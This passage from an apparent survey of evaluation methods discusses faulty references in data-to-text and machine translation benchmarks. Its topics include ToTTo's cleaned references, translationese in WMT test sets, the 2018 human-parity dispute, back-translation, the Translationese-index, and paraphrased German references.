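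*ToTTo* doesn't compare its systems with one trained on the unrevised sentences. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* trained small recurrent networks on those sentences but not on the revised ones, so even together the two papers don't show how much the revision helped. The second paper also shows how well a program can find the text to delete. The program scores each important word by how often it occurs alongside the table's entries in the training data, then marks statements with low average scores as unsupported. On WikiBio, its labels matched human judgement for 87.5% of words but caught only 60% of the unsupported ones.

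The researchers then removed the marked words from the training sentences. On ToTTo, the share of outputs without factual errors rose from 20.6% to 50.0%, but the share of fully fluent outputs fell from 26.5% to 8.8%. One output, "range from 1.25 to 37.", had no subject. The deletion step in ToTTo's annotation also left ungrammatical sentences, as the Becker sentence shows, but later steps repaired them.

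Another network was trained on data that still contained the unsupported words, but it learned them in a separate part that the user can turn down during generation. Raters judged 55.9% of its outputs free of factual errors and 50.0% fully fluent. All these percentages are multiples of 1/34, so the raters probably judged only about 34 texts per system.

Larger models trained on ToTTo's revised references are not fully faithful either. Duong and colleagues trained one Llama 2 model with ordinary fine-tuning and another with their method for reducing unsupported content, then had five annotators compare the two models' descriptions of 125 ToTTo tables. The annotators found the ordinary model more faithful in 15.2% of cases and the model trained with the new method more faithful in 40.0%, with the rest tied.

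*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* found that putting only five ToTTo pairs in the prompt of the model LLaDA raised its BLEU score from 11.3 to 22.0, but lowered the average probability that the table entails the output from 0.78 to 0.52. The model had learned to write more like the references and to keep less closely to the table.

Part of that fall may come from the entailment check. The researchers kept only the highlighted cells of each table, and ToTTo's developers found that 82 of 100 sentences they examined need the page title. If the check did not include the title, a sentence that correctly names the page's subject would count as unsupported. But 12 of those 100 sentences need background knowledge, and a system trained on such sentences does learn to go beyond its table.

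### Gaps in the highlighted cells

ToTTo's annotators highlighted the table cells that support each reference sentence, but these cells are not always enough to write it. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, examined ToTTo's tables on politics. In one of them, Eleanor Holmes Norton wins a 1996 election with 90% of the vote and a Republican gets 7.54%. The highlighted cells include both names and the Republican's party and percentage, but not Norton's. A Llama 2 model gave Norton 7.54% and invented 22.38% for her opponent. After the researchers added Norton's party and percentage to the input, the model got everything right.

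Other errors came from the way the tables present their data. Some cells contain several candidates with their parties and votes, and some columns have only "+" or "−" as a header, which a reader would understand as the change since the last election. When Sundararajan and colleagues corrected such inputs by hand, factual errors fell by 62% and 57% for two sizes of Google's T5 model, and by 52% and 76% for two sizes of Llama 2. The Llama tests used only 40 tables, which the researchers picked for their difficulty. They also seem to have corrected only tables that had already led to an error, so the study doesn't show whether the same changes would spoil correct outputs.

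Each test item uses the cells highlighted by one randomly chosen annotator, but its references include the sentences written by all three annotators. The annotators chose different cells in about a quarter of cases, so a reference can describe a cell that the system was not told to mention.

ToTTo's references also keep the original sentence's choice of facts. Becker's table shows that she came seventh over 100 metres in 1995 and third in the relay. Most readers would probably want to know the relay result, but the Wikipedia sentence left it out, so the reference does too. This doesn't distort the scores, because the relay result isn't highlighted and the system isn't expected to mention it. However, a system trained on ToTTo doesn't learn to choose facts, and someone has to highlight the cells first.

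### Cleaning with a language model

Repairing ToTTo took far more human work than repairing E2E. Dušek and colleagues' script processed all of E2E after tuning on 500 pairs, but its patterns work only for these restaurant attributes. ToTTo's method works for any table a person can read, but it took about 260,000 rounds of annotation, counting three for each candidate in the tuning and test sets, plus the grammar correction.

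A language model might handle varied tables with less labour. In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) fine-tuned models to compare a set of facts with a text and list which facts the text conveys correctly, gets wrong or omits, and what it adds. A text that conveys three facts correctly, gets one wrong, omits one and adds two has a precision of 3/6 and a recall of 3/5. They made the training data by introducing errors into matching pairs of facts and text. For example, deleting a fact from the data turns its mention in the text into an addition.

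They treated the inputs and texts in the cleaned E2E data as matching pairs, but Toyama and colleagues' counts show that this is only roughly true. In a check of 180 training examples, half from E2E, 26 contained a mismatch that the labels didn't cover.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest using their models to audit large collections of automatically paired data and text. They tried this on KELM, a collection of about 18 million machine-written sentences. The best fine-tuned model found 74% of the errors, and annotators confirmed 69% of the errors it reported. GPT-5.1, which they only prompted, found 87%, but annotators confirmed only 64% of its reports. Roughly three in ten reports were false alarms, so neither model is accurate enough to correct a dataset unsupervised, but either could pick out pairs for a person to check.

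They also passed the reported errors to a second language model, which made the corrections. This worked best when the data was changed to fit the text, as Dušek and colleagues had done. On the GenWiki dataset, the F-score for exactly correct facts rose from 40.9 to as much as 50.8 after three rounds. Revising the text to fit the data hardly changed BLEU, which was 53.8 before and at most 53.9 after, partly because the original texts were already good. Both experiments corrected the outputs of other systems, not the references of a test set.

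Additions were the hardest errors to find. On the artificial errors made from WebNLG, the largest Qwen model's F-score was 97 for omissions and 81 for additions. On real E2E outputs with human labels, no fine-tuned model had an F-score above 24 for additions. The human labels for additions are also unreliable, since their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was only 0.10.

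## WMT test sets and the direction of translation

Unlike the developers of WikiBio or ToTTo, developers of translation test sets create one side of each pair by having someone translate an existing text. Scores depend on whether the translation is the input or the reference.

Much of the evidence comes from WMT's yearly competition, which for a long time used mainly news stories. In 2019 it covered 18 language pairs, according to *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)*. Other researchers can reuse the test sets, usually scoring translations with BLEU.

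Until 2018, many WMT test sets were half source-original and half reverse-created. In the 2017 Chinese–English set of 2,001 sentence pairs, about half began as Chinese news translated into English, and the rest began as English news translated into Chinese. The organisers could use every pair to test systems in both directions by swapping input and reference, which halved the cost.

One side of every pair is therefore a translation. For a Chinese–English system, the halves look like this:

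| Half | Input | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Source-original | Chinese by a Chinese journalist | English by a translator |
| Reverse-created | Chinese by a translator | English by an English-speaking journalist |

The references in the source-original half can contain translationese. The reverse-created half has references in natural English, but its inputs are translations. These may be easier to translate than real Chinese news, because translators tend to write more simply, explicitly and conventionally than authors do. Translating them is also an unusual task, since few users want to translate a text back into its original language.

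A translated input can also contain mistakes. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the 2017 set, an English sentence about a book on the Los Angeles Central Library. The translator mistranslated "Library" in the book's title as "museum" in Chinese. Microsoft's system, which had only the Chinese, correctly wrote "Museum". The reference is the original English, so the system loses a match for translating its input faithfully, much as a system loses matches when a WikiBio reference contradicts its infobox.

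### The 2018 claim of human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had reached human parity on the 2017 set. They considered a system at parity if people's scores for its translations did not differ significantly from their scores for human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English version and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a human translation commissioned by Microsoft averaged 68.5, a statistical tie. WMT's reference averaged 62.1. Hassan and colleagues limited their claim to Chinese–English news.

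The Chinese sentences came from both halves of the set. Toral and colleagues suspected that the translated ones favoured the machine, and tested this on 49 documents. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked three English versions of each sentence: Microsoft's human translation, its system's output and Google Translate's. Toral and colleagues then used a statistical method called TrueSkill to turn the rankings into scores. Graham, Haddow and Koehn instead separated Microsoft's published ratings by the original language of the text, in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019). The table shows both results.

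| English version | TrueSkill, Chinese originals | TrueSkill, English originals | Microsoft's ratings, Chinese originals | Microsoft's ratings, English originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human translation | 1.94 | 0.77 | 67.1 | 70.0 |
| Microsoft's system | 1.20 | 1.06 | 64.3 | 73.8 |
| Google Translate | −3.14 | −1.83 | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| WMT reference | – | – | 61.1 | 63.0 |

On texts by Chinese journalists, the human translation did better than the system in both evaluations. On Chinese translated from English, the system did better, though not significantly in Toral and colleagues' test. In Microsoft's ratings, translated input raised the two machines' scores by about 10 and 12 points and the human translation's by only 3. This fits the idea that translated Chinese is simpler. Toral and colleagues found that the original Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary than the translated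 Chinese.

Raters gave the WMT reference 63.0, more than 10 points below the machine translation, even though the reference on this half of the set is the journalist's own English. They were judging it against the Chinese translation, so wherever the translator had made a mistake, the original English looked like a bad translation.

The direction of translation explains only part of the dispute. In Toral and colleagues' test, the human translation was significantly ahead of the machine translation even with the two halves of the test set combined. Their raters could see the neighbouring sentences, whereas Microsoft's saw each sentence on its own. The professional translators among Toral's raters also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than the others did.

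Graham and colleagues found weaknesses in both evaluations. Microsoft had collected over 1,800 ratings per system, but they covered only 181 different sentences, rated about nine times each. Toral and colleagues had only five raters, who often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.25 between the professionals and 0.13 among the others.

Graham and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with crowd workers, using only Chinese originals, shown in document order. The workers rated about 900 different sentences for each English version. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. When the workers rated whole documents instead, the averages were 78.9 and 76.0, but the difference was not significant with only about 110 documents per version. A sample that small would often miss a real difference, so the non-significant result is weak evidence of parity.

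All this shows that the 2018 system fell short on the 2017 set, but it is not evidence about later systems. Similar claims followed the 2019 competition, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined them.

### Effects on scores and rankings

In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhang and Toral (2019) recalculated WMT's human ratings from 2016 to 2018 for 17 translation directions to find out whether the Chinese–English result was an exception. Raters in those years scored outputs against the reference, also on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the top system's average on each part of the test set.

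| Direction and year | Whole set | Source-original half | Reverse-created half |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Turkish 2017 | 53.4 | 40.0 | 65.2 |
| English–Latvian 2017 | 54.4 | 43.2 | 66.1 |
| English–Czech 2018 | 67.2 | 60.6 | 74.4 |
| English–German 2018 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| Russian–English 2018 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 81.0 |

Scores were higher on the reverse-created half in almost every case. The whole-set score made English–Turkish systems look much better than they were on news originally written in English. The effect was smaller for language pairs with better systems and did not clearly depend on how closely the two languages are related.

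Graham and colleagues found the same pattern across all systems in 2017 and 2018. The average gap between the halves ranged from 1.65 points for Russian–English to 18.04 for English–Latvian.

BLEU scores did not follow this pattern. Of 63 English–German systems from 2015 to 2018, all but one scored higher on the source-original half, while all 50 German–English systems scored higher on the reverse-created half. Because the two directions share their texts, the higher-scoring half in both cases consists of the same sentences, which began as English news. The difference probably comes from the texts themselves, such as their subjects or how closely the translators followed the English. BLEU scores on the two halves are therefore not directly comparable.

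The order of the systems matters more to developers than the scores. Zhang and Toral compared the ranking on the whole set with the ranking on the source-original half and concluded that rankings change. The largest shift was in Russian–English in 2016, where PROMT's rule-based system rose from fifth place to a tie for first. Graham and colleagues compared the two halves and concluded that rankings based on human ratings mostly stay the same.

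Some of the disagreement seems to come from errors in Zhang and Toral's figures. For 2017, they report a Kendall's tau of only 0.45 for English–Czech, but the rankings they print for its 14 systems differ by just three swaps between neighbours. That leaves 88 concordant pairs and 3 discordant ones, so tau is 85/91, or 0.93. Their printed Chinese–English rankings for the same year give 0.87, not the 0.63 they report. Graham and colleagues' lowest tau for human ratings in 2017 is 0.72, even though their two halves share no sentences. When Zhang and Toral count statistically indistinguishable systems as tied, most of their tau values are above 0.8.

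BLEU rankings are less stable than human rankings. For Turkish–English in 2018, the Pearson correlation between systems' scores on the two halves of the test set was 0.70 for human ratings and 0.11 for BLEU. This is an extreme case because there were only a handful of systems, but BLEU correlations below 0.8 also occurred for other language pairs in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Graham and colleagues recommended leaving reverse-created data out of future test sets, mainly because of its effect on BLEU. They published a revised version of their paper as *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020).

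### Back-translation

Back-translation is a way to train a translation system on text that has no translation. To improve an English–German system, developers first train a German–English one and use it to translate many millions of German sentences into English. They then train the English–German system on the resulting pairs of machine-translated English and natural German.

Back-translated training pairs resemble the reverse-created half of a test set, since both combine a translated input with natural text in the target language. BLEU gains from back-translation came almost entirely from that half. In English–German at WMT 2018, a Facebook system that relied heavily on back-translation had the highest BLEU of 16 systems on the reverse-created half but only the tenth highest on the source-original half. Human raters had ranked the same system first overall, which casts doubt on one explanation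 for the gap, that back-translation helped with translated input but did little for real source texts.

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, compared systems trained with and without back-translated text in four translation directions. Professional translators rated the outputs against the source sentence, without seeing a reference. Edunov and colleagues standardised the ratings, so 0 is a rater's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Each cell gives the score without back-translation first, then the score with it.

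| Direction | Half | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | source-original | 33.7 → 32.3 | −0.18 → −0.05 |
| English–German | reverse-created | 31.3 → 38.9 | −0.01 → 0.10 |
| German–English | source-original | 40.3 → 38.6 | −0.07 → 0.03 |
| German–English | reverse-created | 43.0 → 48.7 | 0.06 → 0.13 |
| English–Russian | source-original | 31.3 → 31.9 | −0.66 → −0.35 |
| English–Russian | reverse-created | 40.5 → 50.6 | 0.06 → 0.16 |
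| Russian–English | source-original | 43.8 → 41.2 | −0.37 → −0.12 |
| Russian–English | reverse-created | 31.8 → 40.3 | −0.02 → 0.07 |

The translators preferred back-translation in all eight comparisons. In all four translation directions, back-translation raised their ratings more on the source-original half than on the reverse-created half, but it lowered BLEU on the source-original half in three of them. For English–German, the back-translation system also scored lower on the source-original half under four other automatic metrics, including BERTScore, which compares word vectors.

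Edunov and colleagues then tested whether the cause was the input or the reference. They had translators put the references of the source-original half back into the source language. They gave each system both the original source sentences and these new versions, and scored the outputs against the same references. BLEU was higher on the new versions by similar amounts for both kinds of system, so easier input does not explain why only one of them did well on the reverse-created half.

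To test the reference, they had translators translate the reverse-created inputs. Each sentence then had two references, the natural original and the new translation. The table shows how many BLEU points back-translation gained or lost with each reference.

| Direction | Natural reference | Translated reference |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | +7.6 | +2.3 |
| German–English | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| English–Russian | +10.1 | +0.9 |
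| Russian–English | +8.5 | −5.7 |

Both columns use the same inputs and outputs, so only the reference can account for the difference. Most of the gain disappears with a translated reference, and in two directions it becomes a loss. This is the strongest evidence in the study that translationese in the references hides real improvements.

A further experiment suggests that back-translation improved the system by making its output more like natural German. Edunov and colleagues trained two language models, one on each system's English–German output, and measured their perplexity on German news, or how badly they predicted the text. On translated German, perplexity was almost the same without back-translation (37.2) as with it (36.8). On natural German, it was 82.2 without back-translation and 57.4 with it. Both systems' outputs resembled translated German more than natural German. Native speakers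 who compared about 100 pairs of outputs per direction, without seeing the source, also found the back-translation system more fluent. For English–German, they preferred it 50 times and the other system 33 times.

Edunov and colleagues recommend reporting a language model's perplexity alongside BLEU to separate systems with similar BLEU scores. The language model must not be trained on the same text as the back-translation system, or it will assign lower perplexity to that system's outputs because its training data contained similar sentences.

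### Source-original test sets and their side effect

WMT moved to source-original test sets in 2019, as Edunov and colleagues note. The change made the inputs realistic and removed the inflated scores, but the same sentence pairs could no longer be used to test both directions.

As a side effect, every reference is now a translation. Before 2019, a system that wrote natural German could gain BLEU points on the reverse-created half, where the references were natural too. With source-original sets, BLEU compares output only with translated references, the kind that hid the benefit of back-translation. At WMT 2019, a system that relied on large-scale back-translation came first in the human evaluation but eighth by BLEU.

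The direction of translation in a test set can also affect which training methods developers choose. In forward translation, a system translates natural source text, and developers add its output to the training data. Back-translation does the same from natural target text. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that forward translation raised BLEU more on source-original sentences, while back-translation raised it more on reverse-created ones. A developer who tests only on source-original sentences and relies on BLEU would therefore tend to choose forward translation, which trains the system on machine-made text in the target language. BLEU alone can't show whether the gain comes from better translation or a closer match to translated phrasing.

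Returning to reverse-created test sets would bring back the unrealistic inputs. Other options are to use metrics that don't need a reference, to rely on human ratings, or to rewrite the references to remove translationese, as Freitag and colleagues did in 2020.

### The Translationese-index

A direct measure of translationese would show how strongly it affects a given output or reference. Earlier methods mostly sorted texts into translated and original, or gave statistics for a whole collection. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that translationese is a matter of degree, since a translation can be natural and an original text can be stilted. Their T-index grades individual translations.

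It needs two copies of a small language model. Liu and colleagues had larger models translate English paragraphs into Chinese twice, once with an instruction to stay faithful and change nothing to suit Chinese habits, and once with an instruction to write idiomatic Chinese. They trained one copy on the literal versions and the other on the idiomatic ones. For a source text x and a translation y, each copy gives a probability of y given x, and the index compares the two:

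T-index = log P_literal(y | x) − log P_idiomatic(y | x)

A higher value means the translation is more likely under the literal model, and so has more translationese. A single model would also give low probabilities to text on unusual subjects or in an unfamiliar author's style. Those features affect both copies similarly, so subtracting one logarithm from the other largely cancels their effect.

The index was trained only on translations of *Oliver Twist*. It separated literal from idiomatic Chinese with 95.8% accuracy on other passages from the novel, and with at least 90% accuracy on other kinds of text and on translations by a different model. Accuracy fell to 79.0% for German and 82.3% for French. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Liu and colleagues picked the cut-off that worked best on each test set.

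Ordinary machine translations were harder to score. Liu and colleagues had more than ten translation students rate each of 150 translations from 0 to 5. The best version of the index had a Pearson correlation of 0.418 with the average ratings. A separate group of five annotators judged which translation in a pair had more translationese. When all five agreed, the index matched their choice 84.6% of the time. But the annotators often disagreed (kappa was 0.287), sometimes because each translation was unnatural in a different place.

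The training prompt for idiomatic Chinese allowed the model to depart from the source. This is a weakness because the index may partly measure how freely a text is translated. A low value is not evidence that a translation is accurate.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether existing metrics already capture translationese, using three conditions that vary the direction of translation:

| Condition | English input | Chinese reference |
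|---|---|---|
| Standard | natural | human translation |
| Reverse | machine translation of the reference | natural |
| Back-translated | machine translation of the reference | human translation |

In each condition, five language models translated 1,000 English inputs into Chinese. Liu and colleagues report only weak correlations between the T-index and four metrics: BLEU, BLEURT and xCOMET, which use the reference, and CometKiwi, which does not. The four metrics therefore capture little about how natural a translation is, whichever side of the pair is translated, and the T-index adds information they lack.

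This does not necessarily contradict Edunov and colleagues' finding that translated references hide gains in naturalness. The five models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so their translations probably differed greatly in accuracy, and such differences can outweigh any effect of phrasing on a metric. Edunov and colleagues compared systems that differed mainly in their training data, which makes a bias in the references easier to see.

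## Paraphrased references for English–German translation

In 2020, Freitag and colleagues paid linguists to rewrite the German references of WMT's 2019 English–German test set, which has 1,997 news sentences. The inputs were natural text originally written in English, and the rewriting was meant to make the references natural too. They chose this language pair partly because it had attracted the most systems in 2019, with 22.

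Each sentence had two translations. One was WMT's own reference, and the other was written by one of ten professional translators at an agency. The translators received the sentences in shuffled order so that no translator's habits would run through a whole document. Different linguists at the same agency then paraphrased both translations.

### Rewriting as much as possible

At first, Freitag and colleagues simply asked linguists to paraphrase 100 sentences, but the linguists made only minor changes and the automatic scores hardly moved. The second set of instructions told them to change each sentence as much as they could without changing its meaning. They had to read the sentence several times, note its key concepts, write their own version without looking at the original, and then rework any phrases that were still too similar. The instructions also suggested using synonyms, a different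 sentence structure and a different starting point.

One of the English sentences is the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The standard translation keeps its order: *Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben* ("The bells of St. Martin fall silent because churches in Harlem have problems"). One paraphrase puts the cause first: *Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen* ("The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent"). In another, the churches in Harlem are struggling with problems, and so the bells no longer ring.

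The example also shows why scores against paraphrases are so low. If a system produced the standard translation word for word, all 13 of its bigrams (counting punctuation marks as words) would match that translation, but only 4 would match the first paraphrase and only 5 the second. Most of the matches with the paraphrases come from the name of the church and the words next to it.

### Accuracy of the paraphrases

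People then rated from 0 to 100 how well each German version expressed the meaning of the English sentence, with three ratings per sentence. Freitag and colleagues also built combined references by keeping the highest-rated version of each sentence. The table shows the average ratings, along with Kendall's tau between the BLEU ranking of the 22 systems and WMT's human ranking.

| Reference | Adequacy | Tau for BLEU |
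|---|---|---|
| WMT reference | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| its paraphrase | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| its paraphrase | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| better of the two translations | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| better of the two paraphrases | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| best of all four | 95.3 | 0.79 |

The ratings of the combined references are too high, because picking the highest of several noisy ratings favors those that are high by chance. The single references are safer to compare, and paraphrasing lowered the rating of one by 3.5 points and the other by 5.9.

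Freitag and colleagues suspected that part of this loss came from the rating method. A literal translation is easier to check against the English than one with a different structure, so raters may mark down a free translation that is just as accurate. Their 2021 study of the WMT 2020 test set partly supports this. WMT's own raters had placed a paraphrased reference last of ten entries. When Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers rate the same entries, it came fifth, level with the machine translations. Professional translators using the same scale put it third, behind the two ordinary human translations and ahead of all seven machine translations. It also came third with MQM, in which raters mark each error, with 1.41 penalty points per segment against 2.02 for the best machine translation.

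But the paraphrase was also less accurate than the ordinary translations, which averaged 0.75 and 0.91 error points per segment. It had about one major error in every nine segments, which added 0.57 points per segment to its score, while the less accurate ordinary translation had about one in eighteen. Some linguists evidently changed the meaning when they reworded the text.

Scores computed with the paraphrased WMT reference agreed better with the human ranking than scores computed with the original, even though the original was more accurate. An experiment on English–Czech translation also found that the most accurate reference is not necessarily the most useful one.

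### Agreement with the human ranking

The improvement in tau from 0.72 to 0.79 is modest. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so BLEU with the paraphrase put about eight more pairs in the right order. Replacing the WMT reference with the unparaphrased second translation gained about half as much. Paraphrasing that translation raised tau by only 0.01, or about one pair.

The effect is clearer among the best systems, which are harder to tell apart. The seven systems that people rated highest form 21 pairs. Their published BLEU scores with the WMT reference match the human order for 12 of these pairs and reverse it for 8, with one tie. With the paraphrase, the scores match the human order for 19 pairs and tie for the other two. Facebook's system, which people rated first, scores lower than five of the other six with the WMT reference and higher than all of them with the paraphrase.

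For this group of systems, most of this gain is also possible without paraphrasing. When the reference for each sentence is the better-rated of the two standard, literal translations, 18 of the 21 pairs come out right and 2 wrong.

Freitag and colleagues repeated the comparison with other metrics and with a paraphrase of the source-original half of WMT's 2018 test set. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, chrF compares sequences of characters, and YiSi-1 compares word vectors, as BERTScore does. The figures are again Kendall's tau.

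| Metric | 2019, WMT reference | 2019, better of two translations | 2019, paraphrase | 2018, WMT reference | 2018, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| TER | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| METEOR | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

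The 2018 result is the stronger of the two. BLEU's tau rose by 0.16, equivalent to about ten more correctly ordered pairs out of the 120 formed by that year's 16 systems, and the other four metrics also improved. BERTScore and YiSi-1 already give credit for synonyms, so they should have gained little if the standard references' only flaw were that they missed valid wordings.

TER didn't improve in 2019, and with the better of the two paraphrases its tau fell to 0.67. This is probably because almost every output needs heavy editing to match a thorough paraphrase, so the number of edits no longer depends much on translation quality.

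### Three systems with different training

The full set of submissions is not a very sensitive test, because most of the top systems used similar methods. Freitag and colleagues therefore built three systems that differ in how natural their German is. The first was trained only on parallel data (English sentences paired with German translations). The second added automatic post-editing, in which another model rewrites the translation into more natural German. The third added back-translation. Both additions use large amounts of text originally written in German.

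People rated all three for adequacy on the 2019 test set. The other rows of the table show BLEU with each reference.

| Measure | Parallel data only | With automatic post-editing | With back-translation | Same order as people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 | |
| BLEU, WMT reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 | no |
| BLEU, paraphrase of it | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 | yes |
| BLEU, better of two translations | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 | no |
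| BLEU, better of two paraphrases | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 | yes |
| BLEU, best of all four | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 | no |

With the WMT reference, BLEU gives the highest score to the system that people liked least. Automatic post-editing lowers BLEU by 4.8 points, which would lead almost any developer to drop the method, although people rated the result higher. Choosing the better of the two standard translations doesn't help here, even though it corrected most of the ranking of the top seven submissions. Automatic post-editing still comes last even with the reference that has the highest adequacy rating of all four.

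Only the references made entirely of paraphrases rank the three systems correctly. With them, adjacent systems are only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and a random ordering of three systems would be right one time in six. Freitag and colleagues also chose these systems because earlier work had shown that BLEU underrated the ones with more natural output. The test is therefore good evidence that standard references can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence that paraphrased references will rank any given group of similar systems correctly.

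### What the paraphrases change

Freitag and colleagues measured how closely each translation follows the English word order. They used a program to link each English word to its German counterpart, then averaged the distance between the linked positions, which grows as words are reordered. The average was 5.17 for the WMT reference and 5.27 for the second translation, so two sets of professionals working separately had stayed almost equally close to the English order. The paraphrases averaged 6.43 and 6.88. Some of this increase may come from the program making more mistakes on free translations, but the example sentences clearly show that the order changed.

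The table shows how this affects BLEU by listing the 4-grams (counting punctuation marks as words) that Facebook's output most often shared with each kind of reference.

| With standard references | Matches | With paraphrases | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| , sagte er . (", he said.") | 28 | Wheeling, West Virginia | 3 |
| “, sagte er (”, he said) | 14 | von Christine Blasey Ford ("by Christine Blasey Ford") | 3 |
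| fügte hinzu, dass ("added that") | 8 | Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5 ("magnitude 7.5 earthquake") | 3 |

Matching the phrases on the left is weak evidence that the system got the sentence's meaning right. These phrases match when the output and the reference both put "he said" where the English has it. News stories are full of such phrases, so a system that keeps the English structure gets these matches repeatedly, while one that moves the speaker to the front or uses another verb misses them.

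A linguist asked to reword an entire reference can replace "he said" but not the name of a town or the strength of an earthquake. The words a translation can still match are therefore mostly content, which literal and natural translations can both get right. Paraphrasing lowers every system's score but removes the extra points that literal systems get for following the source, rather than directly rewarding natural German.

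### Adding more translations

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to work with several references per sentence. In the 2019 data, BLEU had a tau of 0.75 with both standard translations as references, slightly lower than with the second translation alone. With two paraphrases, its tau was 0.79, the same as with the better one alone.

A second translation would help if its faults were independent of the first one's, but both translators tend to follow the English order, so their translations differ in word choice but share the structure that favours literal systems. Adding the paraphrases to the two translations doesn't help either, and tau stays at 0.75. The few n-grams that match a paraphrase mostly match a standard translation too, so the paraphrases add almost nothing to the match count, which generic phrases still dominate.

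WMT's 2020 data led to the same conclusion for more languages. *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020) covers five language pairs with at least two references each. For most metrics, using all the references together gave a correlation between those obtained with each reference alone, and no metric improved consistently across languages. Mathur and colleagues suggest that extra references may be more useful for weaker systems than for the best ones.

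Generating extra references automatically is cheaper than having people write them. In *ParBLEU*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a multilingual translation model to produce up to 100 paraphrases of each reference sentence. BLEU with these paraphrases agreed better with human ratings of single segments, particularly for translation into English, but the gains were not systematic. In the WMT 2020 results, with a few very weak systems left out, the system-level correlation for English–Czech rose from 0.39 for BLEU to 0.54 for BLEU with paraphrases. For English–German it fell from 0.83 to 0.77, and for English–Japanese from 0.98 to 0.81. Freitag and colleagues had already objected that automatic paraphrases mostly make local changes and leave the sentence structure intact.

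### Tuning a system on paraphrases

A reference that ranks finished systems well may still be a poor guide for building one, because tuning might favor settings that produce bad translations with high scores. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* by rebuilding the winning WMT 2019 English–German system step by step. They made every decision on the 2018 test set and kept the 2019 set for the final comparison.

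For both versions, they kept the cleanest 70% of 38 million sentence pairs, added back-translated news and trained further on older WMT test sets and news commentary. They then added an ensemble, in which four models jointly choose each word, to the version tuned on standard references. They left it out of the version tuned on paraphrases because it had lowered the score there.

In the last step, the system writes 50 candidate translations of each sentence, and a program picks the one with the highest weighted sum of 23 scores. Translation models produce 21 of the scores. Two language models produce the others, one trained on original German news and the other on German machine-translated from English. Freitag and colleagues set the weights automatically to maximise BLEU with the chosen kind of reference. The table shows BLEU on the 2019 data after each step. The last column uses reverse-created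 sentences, whose references are original German.

| Step | Standard reference | Paraphrase | Original German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 40.9 | 12.1 | 34.9 |
| Cleaned parallel data | 42.3 | 12.6 | 35.6 |
| Back-translation | 39.4 | 13.1 | 43.1 |
| Further training on news | 41.1 | 13.6 | 41.3 |
| Ensemble of four models | 43.6 | 13.3 | 42.1 |
| Final version, tuned on standard references | 45.0 | 13.4 | 41.2 |
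| Final version, tuned on paraphrases | 39.8 | 13.7 | 44.0 |

A developer using only the standard references for source-original sentences would have dropped back-translation, which lowered the score by 2.9 points, and kept the ensemble, which raised it by 2.5. With the paraphrased references, the developer would have made the opposite choice both times. Freitag and colleagues suspect that an ensemble favours average wording because it tends to choose phrases that all its models agree on.

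Twenty linguists judged the two final versions on 1,000 sentences. Half rated quality from 0 to 6 while seeing the English, and half chose the more fluent of two German sentences without seeing it. The version tuned on paraphrases averaged 4.72 for quality, and the other averaged 4.27. The linguists found the paraphrase-tuned version more fluent in 63.8% of cases and the other more fluent in 27.2%. The paraphrase-tuned version's BLEU score with the standard reference was 5.2 points lower.

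The examples fit the explanation. For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the version tuned on standard references produced *Morgen ist ein anderes Biest*, a word-for-word translation that makes no sense as a German saying. The version tuned on paraphrases produced *Morgen ist alles anders*, "Tomorrow everything is different". For "You have to tip your cap", the first version literally described tilting a cap, while the second used the German idiom *den Hut ziehen*. Free translation sometimes caused errors. In "Thirty-two percent supported such a run", the version tuned on paraphrases used *Ansturm*, a rush of people, where the literal *Lauf* was correct.

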